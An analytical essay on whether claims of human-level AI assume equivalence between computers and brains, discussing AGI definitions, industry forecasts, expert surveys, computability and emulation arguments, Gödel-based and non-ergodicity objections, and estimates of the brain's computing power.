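# The assumed equivalence of AI systems and human brains in claims of human-level AI

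## What the claims say and five ways a machine could equal a brain

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that performs as well as people on a stated range of tasks. Several heads of AI companies predict that AI will soon reach this level in most knowledge work, meaning paid work that mainly uses and produces information, such as law, accounting, programming, research and management. Many of these predictions rely on a stated or unstated comparison between digital computers and human brains. Philosophers, cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have studied parts of that comparison, but they do not all mean the same thing when they call a machine equal to a brain. The comparison concerns ability, which is a separate question from whether a machine could be conscious.

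### Three claims and the people who make them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A widely cited definition comes from the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a standard for results and doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, mention brains, or say how the systems must work. The Charter calls the timeline to AGI uncertain, so the definition is not a forecast. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which bases the standard on a trait of the system instead of the work it does.

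OpenAI builds and sells the kind of system it defines, so it gains when investors and customers expect AGI soon. In its Charter, it says it expects to need substantial resources and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues object in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that this type of definition reduces scientific, engineering and social questions to economic measures. OpenAI now puts less weight on the term, judging by heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which describes the new principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026.

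Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, said he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks" in a February 2026 Financial Times interview quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He said that for lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which puts the deadline between February and August 2027. The Irish Times' *Will AI really kill most desk jobs* points out that this could mean either that AI will be capable of the work by then or that employers will have handed the work over to it. The second reading depends on how fast firms change as well as on what machines can do.

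Suleyman narrowed the claim in June, saying that he had meant tasks, not jobs, and that AI would help professionals work faster, according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman clarifies months after warning*. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, treated this as a reversal. The February sentence did say "tasks", but "fully automated" is hard to reconcile with only helping a lawyer work faster. Suleyman then shared a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will replace only about 5% of human work over the next ten years, according to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* (2026). Microsoft has a large commercial interest in these claims. It has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, sells the work assistant Copilot, and has begun to train its own frontier models.

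The most exact of the three claims comes from a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), who answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For this survey AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

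- It can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", measured by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same publication words the standard differently, with "top human performance" in place of the 90th percentile.

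The dates need equal care. The institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Supposing that this happens, the median expert put it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065; the median superforecaster said 2047. Someone who repeats "experts expect AGI by 2050" has dropped the condition. Multiplying 80% by the conditional 50% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the same reckoning gives 20% by 2039. (Medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly, so these are approximations.)

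The panelists are also predicting their colleagues' agreement, not the arrival of a machine. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection to a different question from an earlier survey of the same panel. It argues that a guess at what share of a panel will hold an opinion does not yield a probability for the event. The objection has less force here because the institute did ask for a probability, though the event in question is still a vote.

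The institute produces forecasts and does not build AI systems, so it has no product that would benefit from forecasting an early date, although some panelists work in the industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI lab leaders warn about.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites a 1997 definition that requires AI to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and to be usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems on a range of cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps, though both models are now old. A system that works around a poor memory by keeping good files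 might fail a test of memory itself, but it would still meet OpenAI's definition if it did the work well.

### What a large language model is

Most of the systems in these claims are neural networks. A neural network is a program made up of many simple units, whose design owes something to a simplified picture of nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

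y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output y goes on to other units. One unit can do very little, but a large network with suitable weights can turn a photograph into a label or a question into an answer. The weights are set by a training program rather than by hand. The program compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates the error, finds the small change to each weight that would reduce it, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a very large number of examples.

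A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns in this way from very large amounts of text. The training program shows it a passage, and the network gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gave probability p to the piece that came next, the error is −ln p. The error is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Developers usually then train the model further, for example by having people or automatic checks score its answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

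The error in this procedure depends mainly on the output. This matters a good deal for the comparison with brains, because training pushes the network towards the right next word or a good answer but mostly doesn't determine how the network produces it.

### The same answer and the same method

One pupil adds 36 and 59 in columns. Six plus nine is 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1; then three plus five plus one is 9, giving 95. Another pupil notices that 59 is one less than 60, adds 60 to 36 to get 96, and subtracts 1 to get the same answer.

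The two pupils are input-output equivalent because they give equally good answers to the same inputs. They are not process equivalent, which would require them to reach those answers by the same steps and with the same representations, or internal ways of encoding the numbers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called input-output equivalence "weak" and process equivalence "strong". Two systems that go through the same steps will also give the same answers, but systems can reach the same answers through different steps.

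An observer who sees only correct answers cannot tell the pupils apart, but mistakes and timing help. On 36 plus 59, the pupil who adds in columns and forgets the carry writes 85, while the one who rounds and forgets to take away 1 writes 96. The pupil who rounds will probably also be quicker at this sum than at 36 plus 55, where rounding is less useful. Psychologists use such evidence to work out how people solve problems.

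A machine that does no arithmetic could match both pupils on two-digit sums by storing the answers for all 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and looking them up. It would have no entry for 136 plus 59, which each pupil could still work out using the same method as before. Input-output equivalence therefore holds over a range of inputs, and a claim of equivalence is incomplete unless it names that range.

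For knowledge work, a machine meets the relevant standard if a competent judge would rate its work as highly as a human professional's across the range of cases the claim covers. Their answers need not be identical, since two good lawyers will draft different contracts for the same client.

"Human-level" is also incomplete until someone says which humans and which tasks. In a June 2026 interview with The Verge, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman said that chatbots had reached human level in conversation. When pressed for a measure, he described a daily briefing, drawn from his messages and documents, that he said was better than his chief of staff could produce. The human in that comparison is one chief of staff, and the task is writing a summary with suggested actions. He added that millions of people use chatbots for emotional support.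 The interviewer replied that some people are very good at lists and very bad at emotional support, and that a single level for both made little sense.

### Why the material might not matter

A mechanical calculator adds with wheels, an electronic one with transistors, and a pupil with nerve cells. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical materials can carry out the same function. The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied this idea to the mind in the 1960s, and it became a main support for functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, the belief that it is raining is whatever state arises from seeing wet windows, combines with the wish to stay dry, and leads a person to pick up an umbrella. If a machine had a state that played this whole role, a functionalist would not deny it the belief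 merely because the machine is made of silicon.

Both ideas support predictions about AI less than they may seem to. Multiple realizability means that some machine could carry out a mental function, but it gives no reason to think that any particular machine does, or that anyone knows how to build one. Most functionalists also care about how inner states cause one another, so they would not say that the machine with 8,100 stored sums adds in the sense that the pupil does, even if it gives all the same answers. A functionalist can accept that a computer could do what a brain does and still doubt that an LLM does it.

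### Five kinds of equivalence

The word "equal" can now be split into five separate claims about a machine and a brain.

Computability equivalence means that a digital computer with unlimited time and memory could, in principle, run a program that produces whatever the brain produces. Capacity equivalence means that the machine matches the brain's computing power, usually measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s. Learning equivalence means that the machine can acquire people's abilities from the data and training that developers can actually give it. Process equivalence means that the machine uses the same steps and representations as the brain, and performance equivalence means that it does the work as well as people do.

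A pocket calculator equals a brain in some of these ways but not others. It adds numbers better than nearly everyone, so its performance on that one task more than equals a brain's. Its capacity is tiny beside any serious estimate for a brain. It has learned nothing, because engineers built in its procedure, which works on binary digits and resembles neither pupil's method. Besides equal performance, its success establishes only equivalence in computability, and only for arithmetic.

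Conversely, a computer might have as much raw computing power as a brain and still do no useful work because it lacks the right program.

The table sets out what each type of claim depends on.

| Type of claim | Example | Kinds of equivalence it depends on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence-proof argument | The brain is a physical system with general intelligence, so a machine can have it too | Computability | The date, the cost and the method |
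| Hardware-based forecast | Computers will match the brain's FLOP/s by a given year, and human-level AI will follow | Capacity, with computability taken for granted | Whether anyone can write or train the program |
| Extrapolation from rising scores | Suleyman's argument in The Verge | Learning and performance | Whether the machine works as a brain does |
| Definition by output | The Charter of OpenAI | Performance | Everything about the inside of the system |
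| Forecast with an output threshold | The survey of the Forecasting Research Institute | Performance, at a limited cost | The method, and how the ability arises |
| Definition by comparison with the brain | The 1997 definition that METR cites | Capacity and performance | Whether the steps are the same |
| Explanation of human thought | "This network adds in the way that people add" | Process | Whether the system is good enough for paid work |

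Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a short existence-proof argument when he accepted an honorary doctorate at the University of Toronto. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes him as saying "The brain is a biological computer" and reports that he asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. If the brain is a computer, some digital machine could in principle do what people do. Sutskever also said that AI will do all of it in three, five or maybe ten years. Those dates need further support, because a program can be mathematically possible even if nobody has the hardware, data or understanding to produce it. He too has a stake, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, was worth more than $30 billion at the time of the report, with no product or revenue.

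Suleyman's reasoning is easy to mistake for a forecast from hardware, since he talks so much about computing power. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reports that he cited its exponential growth. But he does not compare a computer with a brain. He told The Verge that scores have risen in a "log-linear" way, which means that each tenfold increase in computation brings about the same gain. With S for the score and C for the computation,

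S = a + b log₁₀ C

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to past results. On his figures, developers have raised C by a factor of about 10¹² in 15 years while keeping essentially the same general design, and he expects the next few factors of ten to bring parity with people on many more tasks. The brain's own computing power appears nowhere in this argument. If it turned out to be a thousand times larger than anyone had thought, the line through the scores would stay where it is.

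The argument does assume that more computation, data and practice will keep producing new abilities, and that a higher score means better work. The interviewer pressed Suleyman on the link between training and results. A computer can check code by running it, but it cannot check a legal brief that way, and a lawyer who gets one wrong may face an angry judge. Suleyman answered that good code also takes judgement, and that chatbots had improved at conversation, which has no automatic check either. His example shows that training can work without an automatic check, but not that it will work for law, where good feedback is scarcer and slower than in casual conversation.

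### Why a different process does not settle the matter

Many critics of human-level claims argue that AI systems do not think as people do. If they are right, this refutes anyone who presents an LLM as a model of the human mind, or who infers from its good answers that it reasons as people do. It does not refute OpenAI's definition or Suleyman's forecast, because neither concerns the steps a system takes. Process equivalence would be sufficient for equal answers, but it is not necessary. A different method therefore does not imply worse work, just as a pupil can add correctly without carrying the 1.

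Acemoglu's July 2026 essay, published in a Microsoft AI magazine, comes close to this step. In the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he argues that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, because people reason from a few examples and learn by trial and error and from one another, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data. He concludes that developers should use AI to complement human intelligence. This may be sound advice on what to build, but it would show that AI cannot do the work only if the work requires something that only the human way of learning can supply.

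Acemoglu bases his forecast on AI's performance and adoption, so it does not depend on whether LLMs and brains differ in kind. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026), he estimated that AI could automate simple office and cognitive tasks amounting to about 20% of work in the United States, and that firms would automate about a quarter of these within ten years. Multiplying the two gives the 5% that Suleyman repeated (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05).

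Evidence about how a system works can still count against a claim about what work it can do, because it can help predict where the system will fail. Someone who knew that the adding machine only looks up stored sums of two-digit numbers could predict, before any test, that it would fail at 136 plus 59. A critic who shows how an AI system reaches its answers may likewise be able to say where it will fail. Whether that failure matters depends on which tasks the claim covers. The adding machine is adequate for an office that only adds two-digit numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and nine-tenths of the tasks in each, so a weakness almost anywhere in office work could count against a claim that a system meets it. The critic would then have to name the tasks and show that the system does them worse than a professional at the 90th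 percentile.

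## Can a digital computer do in principle whatever a brain does?

Ilya Sutskever's remark that the brain is a biological computer contains several assumptions. The philosopher David Chalmers laid out the same kind of existence-proof argument as separate premises, so that critics can choose which one to deny.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. By "emulation" he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His premises are:

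1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from using that capacity. "Before long" here means within centuries, which is much longer than Suleyman's 12 to 18 months.

In premise 1, a machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ other than the brain appears to fit this description. A critic who exempts the brain would have to hold that something nonphysical intervenes in brain processes and changes what people do, and that nobody could imitate its effects. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical. He sees little evidence for this stronger claim, but he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

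The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Chalmers supports in two ways. First, he argues from physics that a simulation can follow a machine's microscopic processes as closely as anyone likes, and that this is enough to emulate the machine. Second, he points to the record of scientists improving their understanding and simulations of living things. The first argument supports only the possibility of emulation, while the second bears on what people will be able to do but not on when. Henry Markram, who directed the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to simulate brain tissue, told a conference in 2009 that scientists could build a human brain in ten years, but they had not done so by 2019.

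The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to premise 3, arguing that an emulation could behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute here by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. Claims about knowledge work can also be assessed by behaviour alone, because a client pays for the contract whether or not its drafter has a mind.

His second argument does not require anyone to copy a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Still, the argument matters because it separates making an intelligent system from understanding one.

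In 2010, Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

He also points out that his argument doesn't require the AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain relied on some exotic physical process, engineers might build that process into a new kind of device. This protects the argument against several objections, but it leaves open the narrower question of whether the digital machines in today's data centres could do what a brain does. Answering that question requires a claim about computation.

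### What Turing claimed and what Deutsch added

Many writers have looked for that claim in the Church-Turing thesis, which the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in the mid-1930s. Turing was thinking about clerks, then called computers, who calculated with pencil and paper by following rules. He assumed that such a clerk can recognise only finitely many symbols, see only a limited stretch of paper at once and be in only finitely many states of mind. He then described an abstract device, now called a Turing machine, that has just these abilities and works on a paper tape divided into squares.

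According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person can do by following definite step-by-step instructions. Turing proved that a single "universal" Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine. A modern programmable computer is in effect a universal machine with limited memory.

There are things that no Turing machine can do. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, uses the halting problem as his main example. No program can correctly report, for every program and every input, whether that program would eventually stop or run for ever on that input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes a program's text, uses the checker to test whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite of what the checker reports. Given its own text, the contrary program stops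 if the checker reports that it runs for ever, and runs for ever if the checker reports that it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so this principle applies to it directly, unlike the thesis about clerks. But an ordinary Turing machine does not satisfy the principle even in classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and the machine works in discrete steps. Deutsch therefore introduced a quantum version of the universal machine.

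A weaker principle requires only that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical process to any desired degree of approximation. The essay *QUANTIZED* points out that nobody has deduced even this from the laws of physics, partly because physicists do not yet know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. It gives the evaporation of a black hole as an example of a process that might be impossible to simulate this way, but that process is very different from anything neuroscientists study. The weaker principle does not rule out digital computers either, since they can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly.

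In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland objects to calling Deutsch's principle a version of the Church-Turing thesis. He quotes well-known authors who credit Turing with far more than he proved. For example, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results entail that a standard digital computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. Turing's theorem covers only what Turing machines can do, and his thesis covers only what people following rules can do. Neither rules out that some machine or organ might have a basic operation that a person following rules cannot perform.

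The Church-Turing fallacy is Copeland's name for inferring a computational account of the mind from Turing's thesis. The mistake is easy to make. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who explains it in *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, admits in *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* that he made it in his own encyclopedia article on artificial intelligence. The article went straight from Turing's thesis to the statement that stored-program computers "can reproduce mental processes".

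Copeland's charge rules out a bad argument but does not show that its conclusion is false. Anyone who claims that a digital computer could reproduce a brain must defend the physical principle, or at least a version of it that covers brains, with evidence from physics and neuroscience. An approximate version is enough, because Chalmers's emulation only has to match approximate patterns of behaviour.

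For paid work, computability can also be shown without relying on physics. A function can be uncomputable only if it has infinitely many possible inputs. If the number of inputs is finite, some program gives the right answer for each, if only by storing them all, as the adding machine did with its 8,100 sums. A lawyer handles a finite number of cases in a career, and each can be described in a finite number of words, so a program that answers all of them well exists mathematically. Nobody could build it by listing an answer for every possible description, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Computability equivalence is therefore easy to establish for knowledge work, but it is of little use to an employer, who needs to know whether anyone can find a program small enough to run.

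### What a large enough network can represent

For neural networks, the corresponding result is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved in 1989. Take any continuous function f and a closed, bounded set K of inputs, and choose any margin of error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network g, with a single layer of units between input and output, such that

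|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K, where g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b)

A and C hold the weights, b holds the constants, and σ is the fixed function each unit applies to its total. Any continuous σ works unless it is a polynomial.

Suppose that f(x) = x² and that K runs from 0 to 1. Let each unit give zero when its total is negative and otherwise pass the total on unchanged; write this as r. Ten such units can trace the curve with ten short straight lines:

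g(x) = 0.1·r(x) + 0.2·[r(x − 0.1) + r(x − 0.2) + … + r(x − 0.9)]

This network's error on K is at most 0.0025, and a network with a hundred units can reduce that to 0.000025. The theorem does not guarantee accuracy outside K. At x = 10, the ten-unit network extends its last straight line and gives 18.1, while the correct answer is 100.

Someone who thinks of intelligent behaviour as a function from inputs to outputs may conclude that a big enough network could produce it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) grant that networks can represent such functions, but they point to three things the theorem leaves open. One is whether training on a finite set of examples will find suitable weights, since the theorem guarantees only that they exist. In the example above, the weights followed from the known formula for the curve, but nobody has a formula for drafting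 contracts. Whether training can find good weights in a reasonable time is a question about learning, not computability.

The theorem also covers only bounded sets of inputs, while real work keeps producing cases unlike earlier ones. It further assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate. The correct answer to a tax question can change overnight when a court issues a ruling, but if the ruling is made part of the input, the function from question and ruling to answer stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith think the problem goes much deeper, because in their view no stable function underlies human behaviour and its surroundings.

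### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The oldest of the main objections comes from logic. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used one of Kurt Gödel's theorems to argue that no machine could be an adequate model of the mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose published a related argument in 1989.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. Rapaport gives an informal version of the proof, in which G is the statement "G is unprovable in the system". If G were false, the system could prove it. But a system with true axioms and reliable rules proves only truths, so G would be true, which is a contradiction. G is therefore true, and the system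 cannot prove it.

Lucas reasoned that every computer embodies a formal system, so every consistent computer that can do arithmetic has a statement like G that it cannot prove. He argued that a human being can see that the statement is true, and concluded that "minds are essentially different from machines".

The usual reply to Lucas is that Gödel's proof lets a person conclude only that G is true if the system is consistent. Gödel also proved that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. To outdo a machine that modelled her own mind, a mathematician would have to know that her mind was consistent, and Lucas's argument does not give her that knowledge. Rapaport adds that a second computer could prove that the first computer's G is unprovable and recognise it as true, so this ability does not distinguish people from machines in general.

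Turing had made a related point in 1951. He accepted that any machine would fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. But mathematicians also make mistakes, and he thought this was an unavoidable consequence of their ability to find entirely new methods. If human reasoning is not consistent, Gödel's theorem does not apply to it and Lucas's comparison fails.

According to Rapaport, most logicians reject the argument. He says that only a mathematical proof like the one for the halting problem could show that some mental ability is uncomputable, and that nobody has produced one. The lack of a proof is weaker evidence for computability than it seems, because he also argues that "cognition" is an informal notion and that nobody can prove mathematical theorems about informal notions. There might therefore be no such proof even if the brain did something uncomputable. He proposes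 testing abilities one at a time by trying to write programs for them.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, doubts that digital computers can replicate the spatial insight behind ancient geometry. He asks people what happens to the numbers of corners, edges and faces when a flat cut removes one corner of a solid with flat sides. For a cube, 8 corners become 10, 12 edges become 15 and 6 faces become 7. People often see this by imagining the cut. Rapaport replies that AI need only reach the same results by some computable method, whether or not it imagines anything. In this case, a program can find the answer by counting the corners, edges and faces.

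Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, people could build a device that uses the same processes. Machine intelligence would then still be possible, but a digital computer could not do everything a brain does. It would fall short at knowledge work only where the work depended on those processes, and neither Lucas nor Penrose has shown that drafting a contract or managing a project does.

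### Turing's wager

Another of Turing's observations is relevant to the second premise of the emulation argument. In 1950 he responded to the view that if people were machines, observers should be able to discover the rules they follow. He described a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester, which took a 16-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number, and he did not think a thousand years would be enough.

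Even an observer who entered a new number every two seconds for a thousand years would collect only about 16 billion replies. There are 10¹⁶ possible inputs, so the observer would have seen the reply to about one in every 630,000.

Writers have since given the name "Turing's wager" to the broader conclusion that nobody will work out a detailed mathematical model of a brain within a reasonable time, because a brain is far more complicated than that little program. Turing had used the example to defend the idea that people might be machines, since it shows that failing to find the rules does not mean there are none. It also gives reason to doubt that anyone could recover the brain's program by watching what people do.

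Neuroscientists can record activity inside the brain as well as observe behaviour, although they disagree about how much this will reveal about the brain's program. Developers of large language models don't need that program, because they want only a network that gives good answers. Their task can also be easier than Turing's puzzle. A programmer can make neighbouring numbers produce unrelated replies, but a lawyer will usually treat similar leases in similar ways, so a partial record of her work is some guide to the rest.

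### The argument from non-ergodic systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the mind is physical but hold that AGI is impossible. They argued this in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in their October 2026 paper. They say that computers run algorithms and that algorithms implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing can reproduce behaviour that nobody can model adequately. They classify brains, and the natural and social settings in which brains operate, as complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond to context and have no fixed space of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

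The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly speaking, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For a quantity X that changes with time t, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows without limit

The left side is the average along a single history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. For example, one person who rolls a fair die a thousand times will get an average near 3.5, and so will a thousand people who roll once each.

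Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player tosses a fair coin and has their wealth multiplied by 1.5 for a win or 0.6 for a loss. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so wealth grows by 5% a round on average. But a player who wins half the time has their wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over every two rounds. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, or a loss of about 5%.

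The average can rise even as most players lose money. After two rounds, a player who began with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36, with equal probability. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has about 52 pence, while a few enormous fortunes have raised the average to about £13,150.

AI developers judge a trained network by its average error on a sample of examples, which they treat as an estimate of its error on future cases. The estimate is sound if the future cases come from the same probability distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, and that this condition therefore always fails and even an excellent score does not guarantee later performance.

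Their own example shows that a non-ergodic process can have an exact model. The few lines of arithmetic above describe the gamble completely, and a program given the results of enough rounds could work out the two factors and the odds. Landgrebe and Smith concede that real complex systems are not as simple as the gamble. But then the difficulty comes from other properties of those systems, which they have to identify.

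Non-ergodicity does not by itself prevent learning from the past either. For example, a bag might hold two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. If someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever, the process is non-ergodic, because the average over both possible histories is 50% heads while any single history settles at 90% or 10%. Yet after 20 tosses an observer will almost certainly know which coin it is and can predict well from then on. Learning suffers when the future differs from the past in ways that cannot be inferred from the past. This happens in real life, but evidence is needed to establish how often and in which kinds of work. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a system will fail, just as it doesn't mean that a new employee will.

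### Copying a brain or doing its work

The book's argument also assumes that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. William Rapaport, a computer scientist who worked on AI at the same university as Smith, makes this premise his main target in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He replies that the goal of AGI is "not to recreate the human brain, but to create something functionally equivalent to it".

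Rapaport's distinction between simulating an agent and emulating it is close to the one between input-output and process equivalence. (Chalmers uses "emulation" more loosely.) Rapaport thinks that simulation is enough for most AI researchers, and that a system only needs to fall within the range of human ability, since there is no standard brain to copy. Landgrebe and Smith require process equivalence, although the disputed claim is about performance.

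Landgrebe and Smith object to the physical principle on the grounds that a simulation would require the equations and starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could obtain. This is convincing against a particle-by-particle copy, but people use coarser models all the time. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who would gain nothing from tracking every atom of gas. Landgrebe and Smith also object that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and could not forecast an open environment. But a lawyer's brain cannot forecast one either, and a perfect simulation of her, given the same documents and meetings, would do her job just as well as she does.

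They set a similarly demanding standard for reliability, writing that self-driving cars need the kind that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers have never been that reliable, and that what matters is whether the total number of serious accidents falls. By the same standard, an AI accountant would only have to make fewer or less costly errors than a human one.

He also finds a gap in the impossibility claim. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI with a perpetual motion machine and call it mathematically impossible, but they offer no proof of the kind that exists for the halting problem. He argues that they show only that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully. To rule out future methods, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whose pessimism is an opinion, not a theorem. Their 2026 paper partly supports him. In it, they say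 that their view is compatible with simulation in principle and that the models are unobtainable in practice, but they still claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

Rapaport was defending AI research in general, not the methods of today's companies. In 2023 he thought language models only appeared to understand what they wrote, and that AGI would need them to work alongside programs that reason with explicit symbols. His review therefore does not support Suleyman's dates.

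If learning from the past is useless in a non-ergodic world, it ought to be useless for people too, since they also have only the past to learn from, through their own experience and through evolution. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. This is the most important claim in their case, but their only support for it in the paper is a reference to their book. But professionals prepare for years, and a doctor who meets a new disease relies on what she knows about old ones and often gets it wrong at first. Rapaport argues more generally that people, too, act on partial and imperfect models of the world, and succeed often enough.

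People may still adapt to new situations from far fewer examples than machines need. That difference of degree would be a serious practical limit, but not a mathematical impossibility. Since Landgrebe and Smith believe that the brain is physical, they have to accept that some physical process copes with a non-ergodic world, and that evolution produced it without an explicit model. They could answer that engineers don't have evolution's time or setting, but that objection concerns the resources and method needed to build such a system, not whether what the brain does is computable.

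Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if testers keep supplying new problems that are absent from the training data and that developers cannot tune their systems to. Their reason is that machines will be unable to handle new sequences of text. They acknowledge that models already show measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to keep out leaked answers. They also say that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

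## Can the brain's computing power be compared with a machine's?

Even if a digital computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, it might need more computing power than anyone can build. Forecasters who reason from hardware therefore try to express the brain's computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Their figures estimate how much arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to perform the same tasks as a brain. They cannot measure the brain's FLOP/s directly, because neurons exchange electrical and chemical signals and do no floating-point arithmetic.

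*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives one of the most detailed estimates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He warns that his numbers are back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field with no consensus.

### Counting signals at synapses

When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels to other neurons and reaches them at junctions, the synapses. Each synapse has a weight, which sets how far an arriving spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. The most common estimates count these arrivals and assign some arithmetic to each one:

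FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so the first number lies between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

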